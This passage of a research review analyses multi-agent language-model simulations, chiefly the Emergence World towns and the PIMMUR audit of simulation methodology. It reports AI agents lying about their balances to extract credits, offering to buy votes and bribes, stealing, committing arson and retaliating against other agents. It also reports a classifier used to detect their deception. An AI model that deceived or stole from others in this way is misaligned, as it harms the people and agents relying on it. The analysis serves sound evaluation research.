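To find out what made scenarios hard, the organisers labelled each one in advance with the abilities it should require. The average agent's expected score fell by 10 to 20 percentage points for each of the labels persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions, and "discouraging antisocial behavior", which means recognising uncooperative acts and sanctioning them appropriately. Smith and colleagues also estimated each agent's abilities from its pattern of scores. The best agents differed most from the baseline in persuasion, and the lowest-scoring agents were weak at discouraging antisocial behaviour.

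The labels overlap too much to isolate one ability. Of the five situations, only the reality show has the label for following conventions, so that label's effect can't be separated from whatever else makes the show hard. Only the reality show and the strike have the label for sanctioning, and both also require persuasion and calculation. An agent that failed to stop strike-breakers may have recognized them but argued badly.

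No label covered reputation, although the organisers expected it to matter in both of those situations. One team built its agent around a reputation system, negotiation techniques and principles for managing shared resources. The agent ranked 14th of 26, counting the baseline, which ranked 16th. The ranking is weak evidence about reputation because the agent had so many other features.

Two teams tried to make their agents recognize copies of themselves. One agent looked for copies to cooperate with, and the other switched strategy depending on whether copies seemed to be present. They came 20th and 23rd, both below the baseline. Cooperating with copies doesn't help an agent visiting a group that has none, though these agents may have done badly for other reasons.

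In the last round, the five leading agents and the baseline played each other. The organisers ranked them by Elo, a rating in which an agent with a lead of d points should do better than its rival with probability

1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

An agent called MegaMind led the earlier round with 1588 points, 24 more than the fourth-placed agent. That lead gives MegaMind only a 53% chance of doing better than that agent. Against the other leaders, MegaMind came last of six with 1433 points. The agent that had been fourth won with 1561, and its 128-point lead gives it a 68% chance of doing better than MegaMind.

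MegaMind picked one of several personalities to counter its opponents, while the winner looked for common ground but still considered its own profit. The leaders were so close in the earlier round that a change of order isn't surprising, so the winner's approach may not explain its win. Three other ranking methods also put the winner first, but they put MegaMind fourth instead of last.

The choice of model limits these results even more than the number of scenarios does. Gemma 2 9B sometimes produced irrelevant text, and participants struggled with agents that said one thing and did another. A current model might do much better in the same scenarios, so the scores don't show how well today's agents cooperate with strangers.

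### Five towns with the same rules

In the Emergence World study, Akkil and colleagues varied the model across five towns with the same roles, rules and tools. In four of the towns, all ten agents used the same model. The fifth had three Gemini agents, three Grok, two Claude and two GPT-5-mini.

| World | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | Proposals and votes | Articles added to the constitution |
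|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 58 proposals; 332 votes, 98% in favour | 32 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 55–85% of votes in favour | 12 |
| Mixed | 3 | 237 | 59 proposals, 37% rejected | 15 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 183 | 10 proposals, 80% passed | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | 2 proposals, no votes | 0 |

Crimes here are successful punches, thefts and arson attacks. The crime counts for the four single-model worlds come from a post on the company's website, and the proposal counts for the last three rows come from Gizmodo.

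For the mixed world, the company's post gives 352 crimes, a figure Gizmodo repeats. The paper gives 237, which is the sum of three columns in its table of individual agents: 158 under "Viol.", 24 thefts and 55 arson attacks. The paper is inconsistent about one agent, Flora, listing 28 arson attacks in the table and 56 in the text. Using 56 would raise the total to 265, still well short of 352. The company's figure may include failed attempts or threats, which the paper's definition of crime excludes. The paper's figure is better because it can be broken down by agent.

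A low crime count isn't always a sign of good conduct. The GPT-5-mini agents committed only two crimes, 0.4% of their actions, but they did very little of anything, including what they needed to do to survive, and all died within seven days. The Claude agents were peaceful and active, but an audit of messages confirmed more lies in their world than in any other.

The Claude agents also agreed about nearly everything. Within a day they had passed a tax on inactivity and a rule that public research claims must be testable. Akkil and colleagues treat approval above 85% as a sign of rubber-stamping, and these agents approved 98% of the time even though their prompts told them not to vote for everything. Agents in the mixed world cast more votes than those in any other world, with approval close to 55%. Disagreement between models may have made votes more contested there, but one run isn't enough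 to separate this from the effect of the crises the agents were voting about.

The Gemini world shows that a high crime rate doesn't necessarily destroy a town. Its agents kept committing crimes for the full 15 days, yet all ten survived. They also declared 43 of a possible 90 relationships with each other, more than the agents in any other world.

In the mixed world, agents gave each other 4.4 credits per agent per day, more than five times as much as in the Claude world, but wealth ended up very unequal. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount, was 0.59, compared with 0.48 in the Claude world. This comparison understates the inequality because the measure covers only survivors. With three agents, the standard formula can't give more than 0.67, so a value of 0.59 means that one agent held at least 87% of the credits.

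### How each model's conduct changed

To look for drift, Akkil and colleagues divided each model's violations by its total number of actions.

| Model | Violation rate among copies | Violation rate in the mixed world | Violations in the mixed world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 5.3% | 4.2% | 219, by three agents |
| Grok | 4.6% | 0.4% | 10, by two of the three agents |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% | 5, by two agents |
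| Claude | 0% | 0.04% | 3, by one of the two agents |

The paper attributes Grok's improvement to a "low-violation majority" around it, but describes the same population as a "high-violation majority" when discussing the Claude agents. These descriptions are less contradictory than they sound, because the published rates imply an overall violation rate of about 1.4% in the mixed world, which is lower than in the Grok world and higher than in the Claude world. All four models moved towards this average, as they would if agents adapted to their neighbours, but the changes for Gemini and GPT-5-mini are too small to mean much.

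### The Claude agents

The 0.04% figure for Claude represents three acts out of 8,168, and one agent, Kade, committed all of them. On the tenth day, after Flora had burned down Kade's home twice and the shared library twice, Kade threatened Flora and then stole from it twice. The threat is not a crime under the paper's own definition. Lovely, the other Claude agent, lived in the same town and committed no violations.

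Chance could explain why Kade committed violations in the mixed world but not in the Claude world. In the mixed world, Kade committed three violations in 4,122 actions. At that rate, we would expect 1.3 violations in the 1,826 actions Kade took in the Claude world, and we would see none about 26% of the time. The other nine Claude agents in that world also committed none, which makes the contrast stronger. But Kade's three violations were part of one quarrel, so they are closer to one event than to three.

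Kade stole only from the agent that had burned down its home. This looks much more like retaliation than the adoption of a new norm, although the company's post says that a safe agent can "learn" unsafe norms from its peers. An agent that steals its credits back from a thief may still think theft is wrong and regard its own act as punishment. If it had learned from its neighbours that theft was acceptable, it should also be willing to steal from agents that never harmed it.

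Retaliation still matters to developers, because a user whose agent steals from a competitor's agent won't be much reassured that the other agent started it. Kade broke a rule when it shared a world with other models that it had kept among copies of itself, and a test that ended after a week would have missed this.

In most respects, though, the Claude agents continued to behave well. On the twelfth day, Lovely published an analysis of the town's aggression and scientific output, which cited earlier work by Kade and made four predictions to be checked later. It also built a brick monument to agents that had died. When only a few agents were left, Kade and Lovely wrote a letter welcoming a newcomer called Lux. The others had voted to create Lux, and the town hall had marked the decision as carried out, but Lux never appeared.

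### The Grok agents

Grok's change is much larger. The three Grok agents in the mixed world committed ten violations in 2,277 actions, but at the Grok world's rate they would have committed about 105. The difference is also large per agent. Agents in the Grok world committed 18 crimes each in about four days, while the Grok agents in the mixed world committed about three each over the whole run. Raising the mixed world's count by half to match the company's higher total would hardly change the comparison.

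The difference between the two worlds could have arisen without peaceful neighbours setting an example, because Grok agents may mostly retaliate rather than start fights. In the Grok world, Blackbox punched Anchor within hours of the start, Anchor hit back at once, and later threats and thefts followed the same pattern. If Grok agents strike mainly when struck, ten of them can keep a feud going, while three among calmer agents have fewer feuds to join. The group would then affect how the agents behave without changing their standards.

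Grok's roles also differed between the two worlds. In the Grok world, it played all ten, including Anchor, which is instructed to manufacture conflict and use physical confrontations, and Flora, whose prompt suggests destabilizing rivals. In the mixed world, Gemini played both of these, and Grok played only Blackbox, Genome and Anvil. A fair comparison would compare Grok in those three roles across both worlds. Blackbox committed nine of Grok's ten violations in the mixed world, so the choice of roles could make a considerable difference.

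Akkil and colleagues argue that the model matters more than the role, because Kade's violation rate was 0.07% when it ran on Claude and 3.6% when it ran on Grok. But the Claude figure comes from the mixed world and the Grok figure from the Grok world, so Kade's neighbours changed along with its model, and we can't tell which change was responsible.

The two rates also cover different lengths of time. The Grok world lasted only about four days, so its rate covers only a town's first days, while the mixed world's rate covers a much longer period. The available evidence suggests that this isn't the main explanation for the difference in rates. An automated tally of suspicious actions, which overcounts, recorded 315 in the Grok world over the first four days and 47 in the mixed world over the same period. The mixed world grew more violent later, so new towns aren't always violent.

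### Two agents and most of the crime

Flora and Mira, both running on Gemini, committed 216 of the mixed world's 237 violations (91%). The third Gemini agent, Anchor, committed three. Flora broke the rules in 7.8% of its actions and Anchor in 0.6%, even though they shared a model and a town and Anchor was the one told to create conflict.

Agents on the same model differed so much that an average over two or three of them depends heavily on which agents are included. The study tried only one assignment of models to roles. If Flora and Mira had run on Claude, and Kade and Lovely on Gemini, the mixed world might have been far more peaceful, or Claude's violation rate might have been far higher.

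Violations in the mixed world rose quickly and then levelled off, which the paper suggests could reflect saturation or restraint that developed within the group. The company's post mentions a simpler reason, that seven of the ten agents died. Since dead agents can't commit crimes, the levelling off is evidence of restraint only if the survivors broke fewer rules per action than before.

### What would settle it

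Akkil and colleagues list among their findings that an agent's alignment depends partly on the population around it, but they also say that their observations are illustrations and not causal claims about the models. The second position fits the evidence better.

The main obstacle to attributing the drop in Grok's violations to mixing models is that the detailed figures come from one run per world. Agents in a town influence each other, so their thousands of actions aren't independent and still amount to one run. If mixing models made no difference and rates varied from run to run, Grok's violation rate would be lower in the mixed world half the time. With five runs of each kind, Grok's rate would be lower in every mixed run than in every Grok-only run by chance only once in 252 times. The researchers repeated each configuration, but they don't report whether the drop recurred.

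A direct test would keep one agent fixed and change its neighbours. Researchers could run Blackbox on Grok and surround it with nine Claude agents in some runs and nine Grok agents in others, then repeat the test with other roles. They could count first strikes separately from retaliation. If Blackbox started fewer fights when surrounded by Claude agents, that would be good evidence of drift. If it only retaliated less, its neighbours had probably provoked it less.

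Press reports have been less careful about causes. In the Grok world, five agents had broken the rules by the end of the first day. Yet Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* reports that, according to the researchers, the models were inclined towards crime because they had ample time to develop distinct personalities.

The developer also has a commercial interest in how people read the study. Fortune (2026) describes Emergence AI as an enterprise AI startup, a company that sells AI systems to businesses. In its post, the company concludes that training alone can't reliably constrain agents and that formally verified safeguards must become a foundation of autonomous systems. Such safeguards would check each action while the system runs and block any that failed.

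This argument is reasonable. A program that disabled the theft tool would have stopped both Kade and Flora from stealing, and nobody would have needed to predict how either would behave alongside other models. But every town in the study had the same safeguards, which deliberately left theft, assault and arson possible. The results show that written prohibitions often failed, but the study didn't test the stronger safeguards the company recommends.

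## Telling emergence from what was built in

Suppose a run with the ten agents and the store of credits ends with everyone refusing to lend to Agent 7 and fining agents that hoard. The group seems to have developed a reputation system and a norm. A researcher who wants to claim this has to rule out four other explanations:

- The prompt asked for it. If the instructions mention fairness or tell agents to remember who repays, the agents may simply be following them.
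- The model recognised the experiment. It has read about cooperation games and behaves as the players in them are supposed to.
- All ten agents share one model's habits. Each would have fined a hoarder on the first day, before meeting any of the others.
- The measuring tool misread the logs. A second language model labelled the messages, and it counted complaints about hoarding as fines.

Several of these can be true of the same run.

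### An audit of 576 simulations

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) examines how often published simulations fail to rule out such explanations. The researchers registered their plan in advance, searched four databases, and found 576 simulation studies in 350 papers from December 2022 to May 2026. They checked each study against six requirements, whose initials spell PIMMUR. The table shows the percentage of studies that met each requirement.

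| Requirement | What it demands | All 576 studies | Norms, institutions and culture (27) | Cooperation, reciprocity and trust (29) | Open-ended societies (10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profile | Agents have different backgrounds, traits or roles | 85.4 | 76.0 | 75.9 | 100 |
| Interaction | One agent's output affects another agent | 92.6 | 88.9 | 96.6 | 100 |
| Memory | Agents keep information between rounds | 83.5 | 81.0 | 92.3 | 100 |
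| Minimal control | The prompt doesn't steer agents towards the result | 46.7 | 60.0 | 54.2 | 37.5 |
| Unawareness | Fewer than three of six models recognise the experiment | 37.7 | 40.0 | 29.2 | 87.5 |
| Realism | The researchers compare results with human data | 36.1 | 24.0 | 36.0 | 0 |

Of the studies, 91.1% failed at least one requirement, and only 14 (2.4%) met all six. The rest failed none but left out information needed to judge them on every requirement. The percentages in the table exclude cases where this information was missing, which probably makes the field look better than it is, since a paper that doesn't publish its full prompts is unlikely to have used unusually careful ones.

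To test for recognition, the researchers showed each study's instructions to six frontier models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, and asked which social phenomenon the user was studying. The models answered correctly in 65.2% of cases. At least three models recognised 17 of the 24 cooperation studies with usable prompts, but only one of the eight open-ended societies. This makes sense, because the prisoner's dilemma is a much more famous experiment than a town with a library and a police station. The open-ended societies did worse on steering, and only three of the eight passed that test. Recognition is therefore the more likely problem in a donation game, while steering by the prompt is more likely in a simulated town.

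A model that recognizes an experiment may reproduce the usual result from memory, as Barrie and Törnberg argued about naming games. But a model that can name an experiment when asked may not use that information while playing. The test question, whether the instructions replicated a social experiment, was also a strong hint. The 65.2% is better read as the share of cases in which recognition could have affected the result, whether or not it did.

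*The PIMMUR Principles* also claims that the problem grows as models improve, because older models recognised only 50.8% of experiments in a pilot review. But the pilot covered just 39 papers, so the difference may come partly from the choice of papers. Running the older models on the same 576 studies would show whether it does.

We can learn little about shared habits from the audit. A study meets the Profile requirement if its agents have different personalities, jobs or life stories, even if they all run on the same model. Ten copies of GPT-4o with ten different job titles would meet the requirement, though they might all have fined hoarders from the start.

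### Two experiments that changed when rebuilt

The researchers also rebuilt five published experiments to see whether the results would hold. One came from *From Skepticism to Acceptance* (2024), which simulates how fake news spreads. In the reproduction, 30 agents run on GPT-3.5 Turbo, and two of them start with a false story. In each of 20 rounds, every agent talks to three others, reflects on what it has heard, and decides whether to believe the story.

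The original prompt included the sentence "As humans often exhibit confirmation bias, you should demonstrate a similar tendency", and then explained that agents should favour information that fits their existing beliefs. The researchers ran each of six stories three times with this instruction and three times without it. The average share of agents that believed the story at the end was 56.1% with the instruction and 32.8% without it.

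The logs help explain the drop. Agents given the instruction repeated it in their reasoning and endorsed the story. Agents without it often asked for independent verification, or rejected a claim about hurricanes at the equator on geographical grounds. Once the prompt no longer drove the result, the model's existing knowledge had more influence on it. A simulation of this kind may reveal more about which stories a model accepts as plausible than about how stories spread.

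The size of the effect is uncertain because runs varied a lot. The paper's test statistic doesn't match its p-value of 0.011, though the published spreads give roughly that p-value if all 18 runs in each condition were independent. A gap of 16 percentage points remained when the researchers reworded the prompts, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

The other reproduction tests a theory by the psychologist Fritz Heider, who argued in 1946 that people prefer balanced relationships. If Agent 4 likes Agent 2 and Agent 2 dislikes Agent 7, Agent 4 should come to dislike Agent 7 too. In *Large Language Models Can Achieve Social Balance*, Cisneros-Velarde (2024) told each agent who liked whom and then asked whether its new opinion of another agent would be positive or negative.

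In the rebuilt version, three agents running on Llama 3 70B have names and personalities, talk to each other, and must work out from the conversation who likes whom. They describe their opinions in their own words, and a program classifies each description as positive or negative. The researchers ran each of the 64 possible starting combinations of likes and dislikes ten times. The share of runs that ended in balance fell from 60.7% in the original design to 34.4% in the new one.

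Recognizing Heider's theory probably influenced the agents in the original design, who often cited it by name when they explained their choices. In the new design, an agent that had befriended two others who were enemies of each other typically remarked on the tension and stayed friends with both.

But the new design also hid the facts that balance depends on. If Agent 4 doesn't know that Agent 2 dislikes Agent 7, it can't take Agent 2's side. Similarly, hiding Agent 7's unpaid loans would make an experiment on reputation harder to recognise, but would also leave Agent 7 without a reputation. It would be fairer to give agents the same facts less obviously, such as through remarks in a conversation, and then observe what they do instead of asking for an opinion.

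### How far the criticism reaches

*The PIMMUR Principles* targets claims that simulated societies behave like human ones. It exempts from all six requirements studies that only examine how a group of machines behaves. The comparison with human data is clearly irrelevant to such studies, because Grok agents can have a feud whether or not humans would. Yet studies failed this requirement most often, and the audit's examples of open-ended societies include Moltbook, where the agents do not stand in for humans. The 91.1% figure is therefore a poor measure of how unreliable research on AI agents is.

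Steering and recognition still matter for such research. If the prompt told ten agents to follow a norm, it is wrong to claim that they developed it among themselves, regardless of what humans would have done.

The audit's judgements about steering are also fairly rough. The same six models read each prompt and decided whether it pushed agents towards the study's result. The researchers compared the models' verdicts with human ones on 33 simulations, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. The average kappa was 0.49, which means that if both judges flag half of all prompts, they agree about 75% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

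The models' ratings also varied widely. Across all the studies, GPT-5.6 Terra rated 28% of prompts free of steering and Gemini 3.7 Flash rated 73% free of it. For studies of norms, institutions and culture, the figures were 15% and 70%. Some models often flagged prompts for giving agents personality traits, which the human judges considered legitimate. The 60% in the table combines these very different ratings, so a ten-point gap between two kinds of study is weak evidence of a real difference.

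One of the five reproductions largely confirmed the original result. In a 2023 simulation by De Marzo, Pietronero and Garcia, agents join a network one at a time and choose whom to befriend, and a few agents end up with far more friends than the rest. The original prompt lists how many friends each agent has, so newcomers can easily pick the popular ones. In the rebuilt version, newcomers talk to every member and choose based on their impressions. The distribution of friends had much the same shape in both versions, with no statistically significant difference in how steeply the distribution fell off.

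In the other two reproductions, messages passed along a chain lost their meaning faster when the prompt stopped asking for accuracy, and agents followed the majority less when they had to infer its opinion from conversation. A single sentence in a prompt can therefore create much of a social phenomenon. The reproductions can't establish how often this has happened in the other studies, because the researchers chose all five experiments for breaking a requirement and having public code. All the reproductions used older models, and none tested a reputation system, a norm with sanctions or a naming game.

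### Checking accusations against a ledger

Even with a neutral prompt, researchers can misread what the agents did. The Emergence World study offers an unusually good check on this because its database records every credit transfer and vote. Akkil and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash read all the logged actions in the five towns and flag possible deception, then compared each flag with the records.

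| World | Flags | Confirmed | Staged experiments | False alarms | Uncheckable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 29 | 18 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed | 28 | 12 | 0 | 7 | 9 |
| Gemini | 16 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 8 |
| Grok | 8 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The records confirmed 39 of the 81 flags. Most of these were false pleas for help, in which an agent told others it had no credits and would soon shut down, while the ledger showed it had some. One Grok agent held about 15 credits while saying it was dying and needed one. It repeated this over several messages, so it was probably not just working from an outdated balance.

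The classifier's false alarms included some true accusations. In the Gemini world, an agent complained that Anvil had stolen five credits and committed arson. The logs show that Anvil had done both, but the classifier flagged the complaint as a fabrication. It also wrongly flagged offers to pay for votes as lies. All four flags against the Claude agents in the mixed world were mistakes of this kind.

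The uncheckable flags were on claims such as "I rewrote the ledger". No tool lets an agent rewrite the ledger, but the database can't show whether the agent was bluffing, speaking metaphorically or adding to a story the agents were telling each other.

Because of these errors, the classifier alone would overestimate lying in some towns much more than in others. The raw counts for the Claude and mixed worlds are almost equal, at 29 and 28. After the check, every flag in the Claude world describes a false statement or a plan to spread one, but fewer than half of the mixed world's flags are confirmed.

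The Claude world had no recorded crimes but the most confirmed deception, largely because the two measures cover different acts. Agents lie using the ordinary speech tools, so their lies aren't counted as crimes the way punches, thefts and arson attacks are. Claude agents got credits from their neighbours by lying about their balances instead of stealing.

The Claude count was also higher because its lies were about balances, which can be checked against the ledger, while many suspicious messages in the Gemini and mixed worlds were too vague to confirm. Another reason is that the Claude town lasted much longer than the Grok town. The Claude town had 18 confirmed lies in 15 days and the Grok town had four in about four days, so both had roughly one a day.

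The totals also depend on whether one counts messages or episodes. A false plea sent to five neighbours counts as five lies, and Akkil and colleagues estimate that the 29 Claude flags came from only about six episodes. In two of those, agents spread false claims as an experiment to see how others would react. The researchers left open whether to call these violations. The prompts for several roles told agents to run social experiments, so the instructions are a likely cause of at least these two episodes.

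The choice between counting attempts and counting completed acts can change the results even more, making corruption look widespread or almost absent. The Grok agents made about 25 offers to buy votes and five offers of bribes. Across all five towns, Akkil and colleagues could confirm only two traded votes and no completed bribes.

### Counting runs instead of agents

Because agents in the same run influence each other, they provide less evidence than their number suggests. If m agents each provide one observation, they are worth about

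m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent observations. Here ρ measures how much more alike agents in the same run are than agents from different runs, from 0 (no more alike) to 1 (identical). With ten agents and ρ = 0.5, the result is 10/5.5, or about 1.8. In a naming game that ends with all 24 agents saying "M", ρ is 1, so the 24 agents are worth one observation. Adding more agents to that run would tell us nothing more about how often groups choose "M".

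It takes many runs to show that something is rare. Suppose a fishery collapses with probability p in each run. The probability that five runs all survive is (1 − p)⁵. To find the highest value of p that five successes can't rule out at the 95% level, we set this equal to 0.05:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/5) = 0.45

All five GPT-5.4 Mini groups in Rehm's fishery with abundant fish got through without starvation, but the true failure rate could still be as high as 45%. At that rate, five groups in a row would survive about one time in 20.

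| Runs with no collapse | Highest collapse rate they leave open |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |

Comparing two set-ups also takes several runs of each. Suppose a researcher runs a town three times with gossip and three times without, and every run with gossip is more cooperative than every run without it. If gossip made no difference, this would still happen one time in 20. Three runs of each set-up can't give stronger evidence than this if the researcher only compares their ranks.

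### Controls that separate the explanations

The most direct test of a prompt is to remove the suspect sentence and run the simulation again. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models*, do this with matched pairs of runs that have the same model, agents, world and starting conditions, but only one run in each pair includes the sentence. Before testing any sentence, they check that the outcome can both rise and fall. If the ten agents already grant every loan, for example, no added rule could make them lend more.

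One test used a public-goods game, in which agents decide how much to contribute to a shared pot. It covered five candidate sentences and 268 combinations of model and wording. Different ways of expressing a dislike of inequality sometimes pushed contributions in opposite directions, and moving a sentence within an agent's profile could change its effect. A researcher who wants a neutral prompt should therefore test several versions, because repeated runs of one version only show the effect of that version.

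To test whether a reputation matters, researchers can remove agents' memories or block their gossip. If other agents still refuse to lend to Agent 7 when they can't know about its defaults, they must be refusing for another reason, such as its name. But an agent that receives no gossip also has a shorter prompt and may no longer expect others to judge it. A better control keeps the messages but shuffles the names in them, so that Agent 7's defaults are attributed to random agents. The agents then read just as much gossip but can't learn from it whom to trust.

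The timing of a change can also help show what caused it. In another of their simulated worlds, Liu and colleagues tested whether cooperation spreads from agent to agent. Some of the added sentences changed contributions in the first period, before agents had seen what their partners did, so imitation couldn't have caused these changes. Likewise, if the ten agents fine hoarders just as often in the first hour as in the third week, the group's history probably isn't the reason.

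Relabelling the options tests whether agents are responding to loaded words. The program can call the two actions "J" and "F" instead of "cooperate" and "defect", and swap the letters between runs. This removes the hint that one action is more decent, though agents may still recognise the game from its payoffs. A stronger test is to change the payoffs so that the textbook answer is wrong, as Bin Tareaf did with the ultimatum game.

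Researchers can also check for recognition without asking the model. Barrie and Törnberg mention looking for signs of it in the model's internal activity, or measuring how well the model predicts the text of the prompt. *The PIMMUR Principles* suggests using models trained only on old texts, such as Talkie-13B, whose training data should not include experiments devised later. Such a model could not recite Axelrod's work from the 1980s, but its training text would still include a great deal about debts, gossip and punishment. This control therefore tests for memorised experiments but not for ideas about fairness learned from ordinary writing.

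Researchers can test whether agreement comes from shared habits by mixing different models. They could first ask each model, on its own, whether hoarders deserve a fine, and then form groups from models that disagree. If each group settles on one answer, but the answer differs between groups, shared habits can't easily explain the result. If every group adopts the same model's answer, that model may just be less likely to change its answer or better at persuading the others. Mixing models can also cause normative drift, so it does more than remove one source of bias.

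The measuring tool also needs a control. Researchers can check a sample of its labels by hand and run it on logs where the behaviour is impossible. Anything it labels as a fine in a world with no way to impose fines is a mistake, and counting these shows roughly how often it makes them.

Researchers can combine several of these controls without multiplying the number of runs. Suppose they can do 40 runs with the ten agents. They could use either the original prompt or a neutral one, either accurate gossip or gossip with shuffled names, and either one model or a mixture. That gives eight combinations, with five runs each. Every run counts towards all three comparisons, so each comparison is between two groups of 20 runs. Relabelling needs no extra runs, because the program can rename the options at the start of each run.
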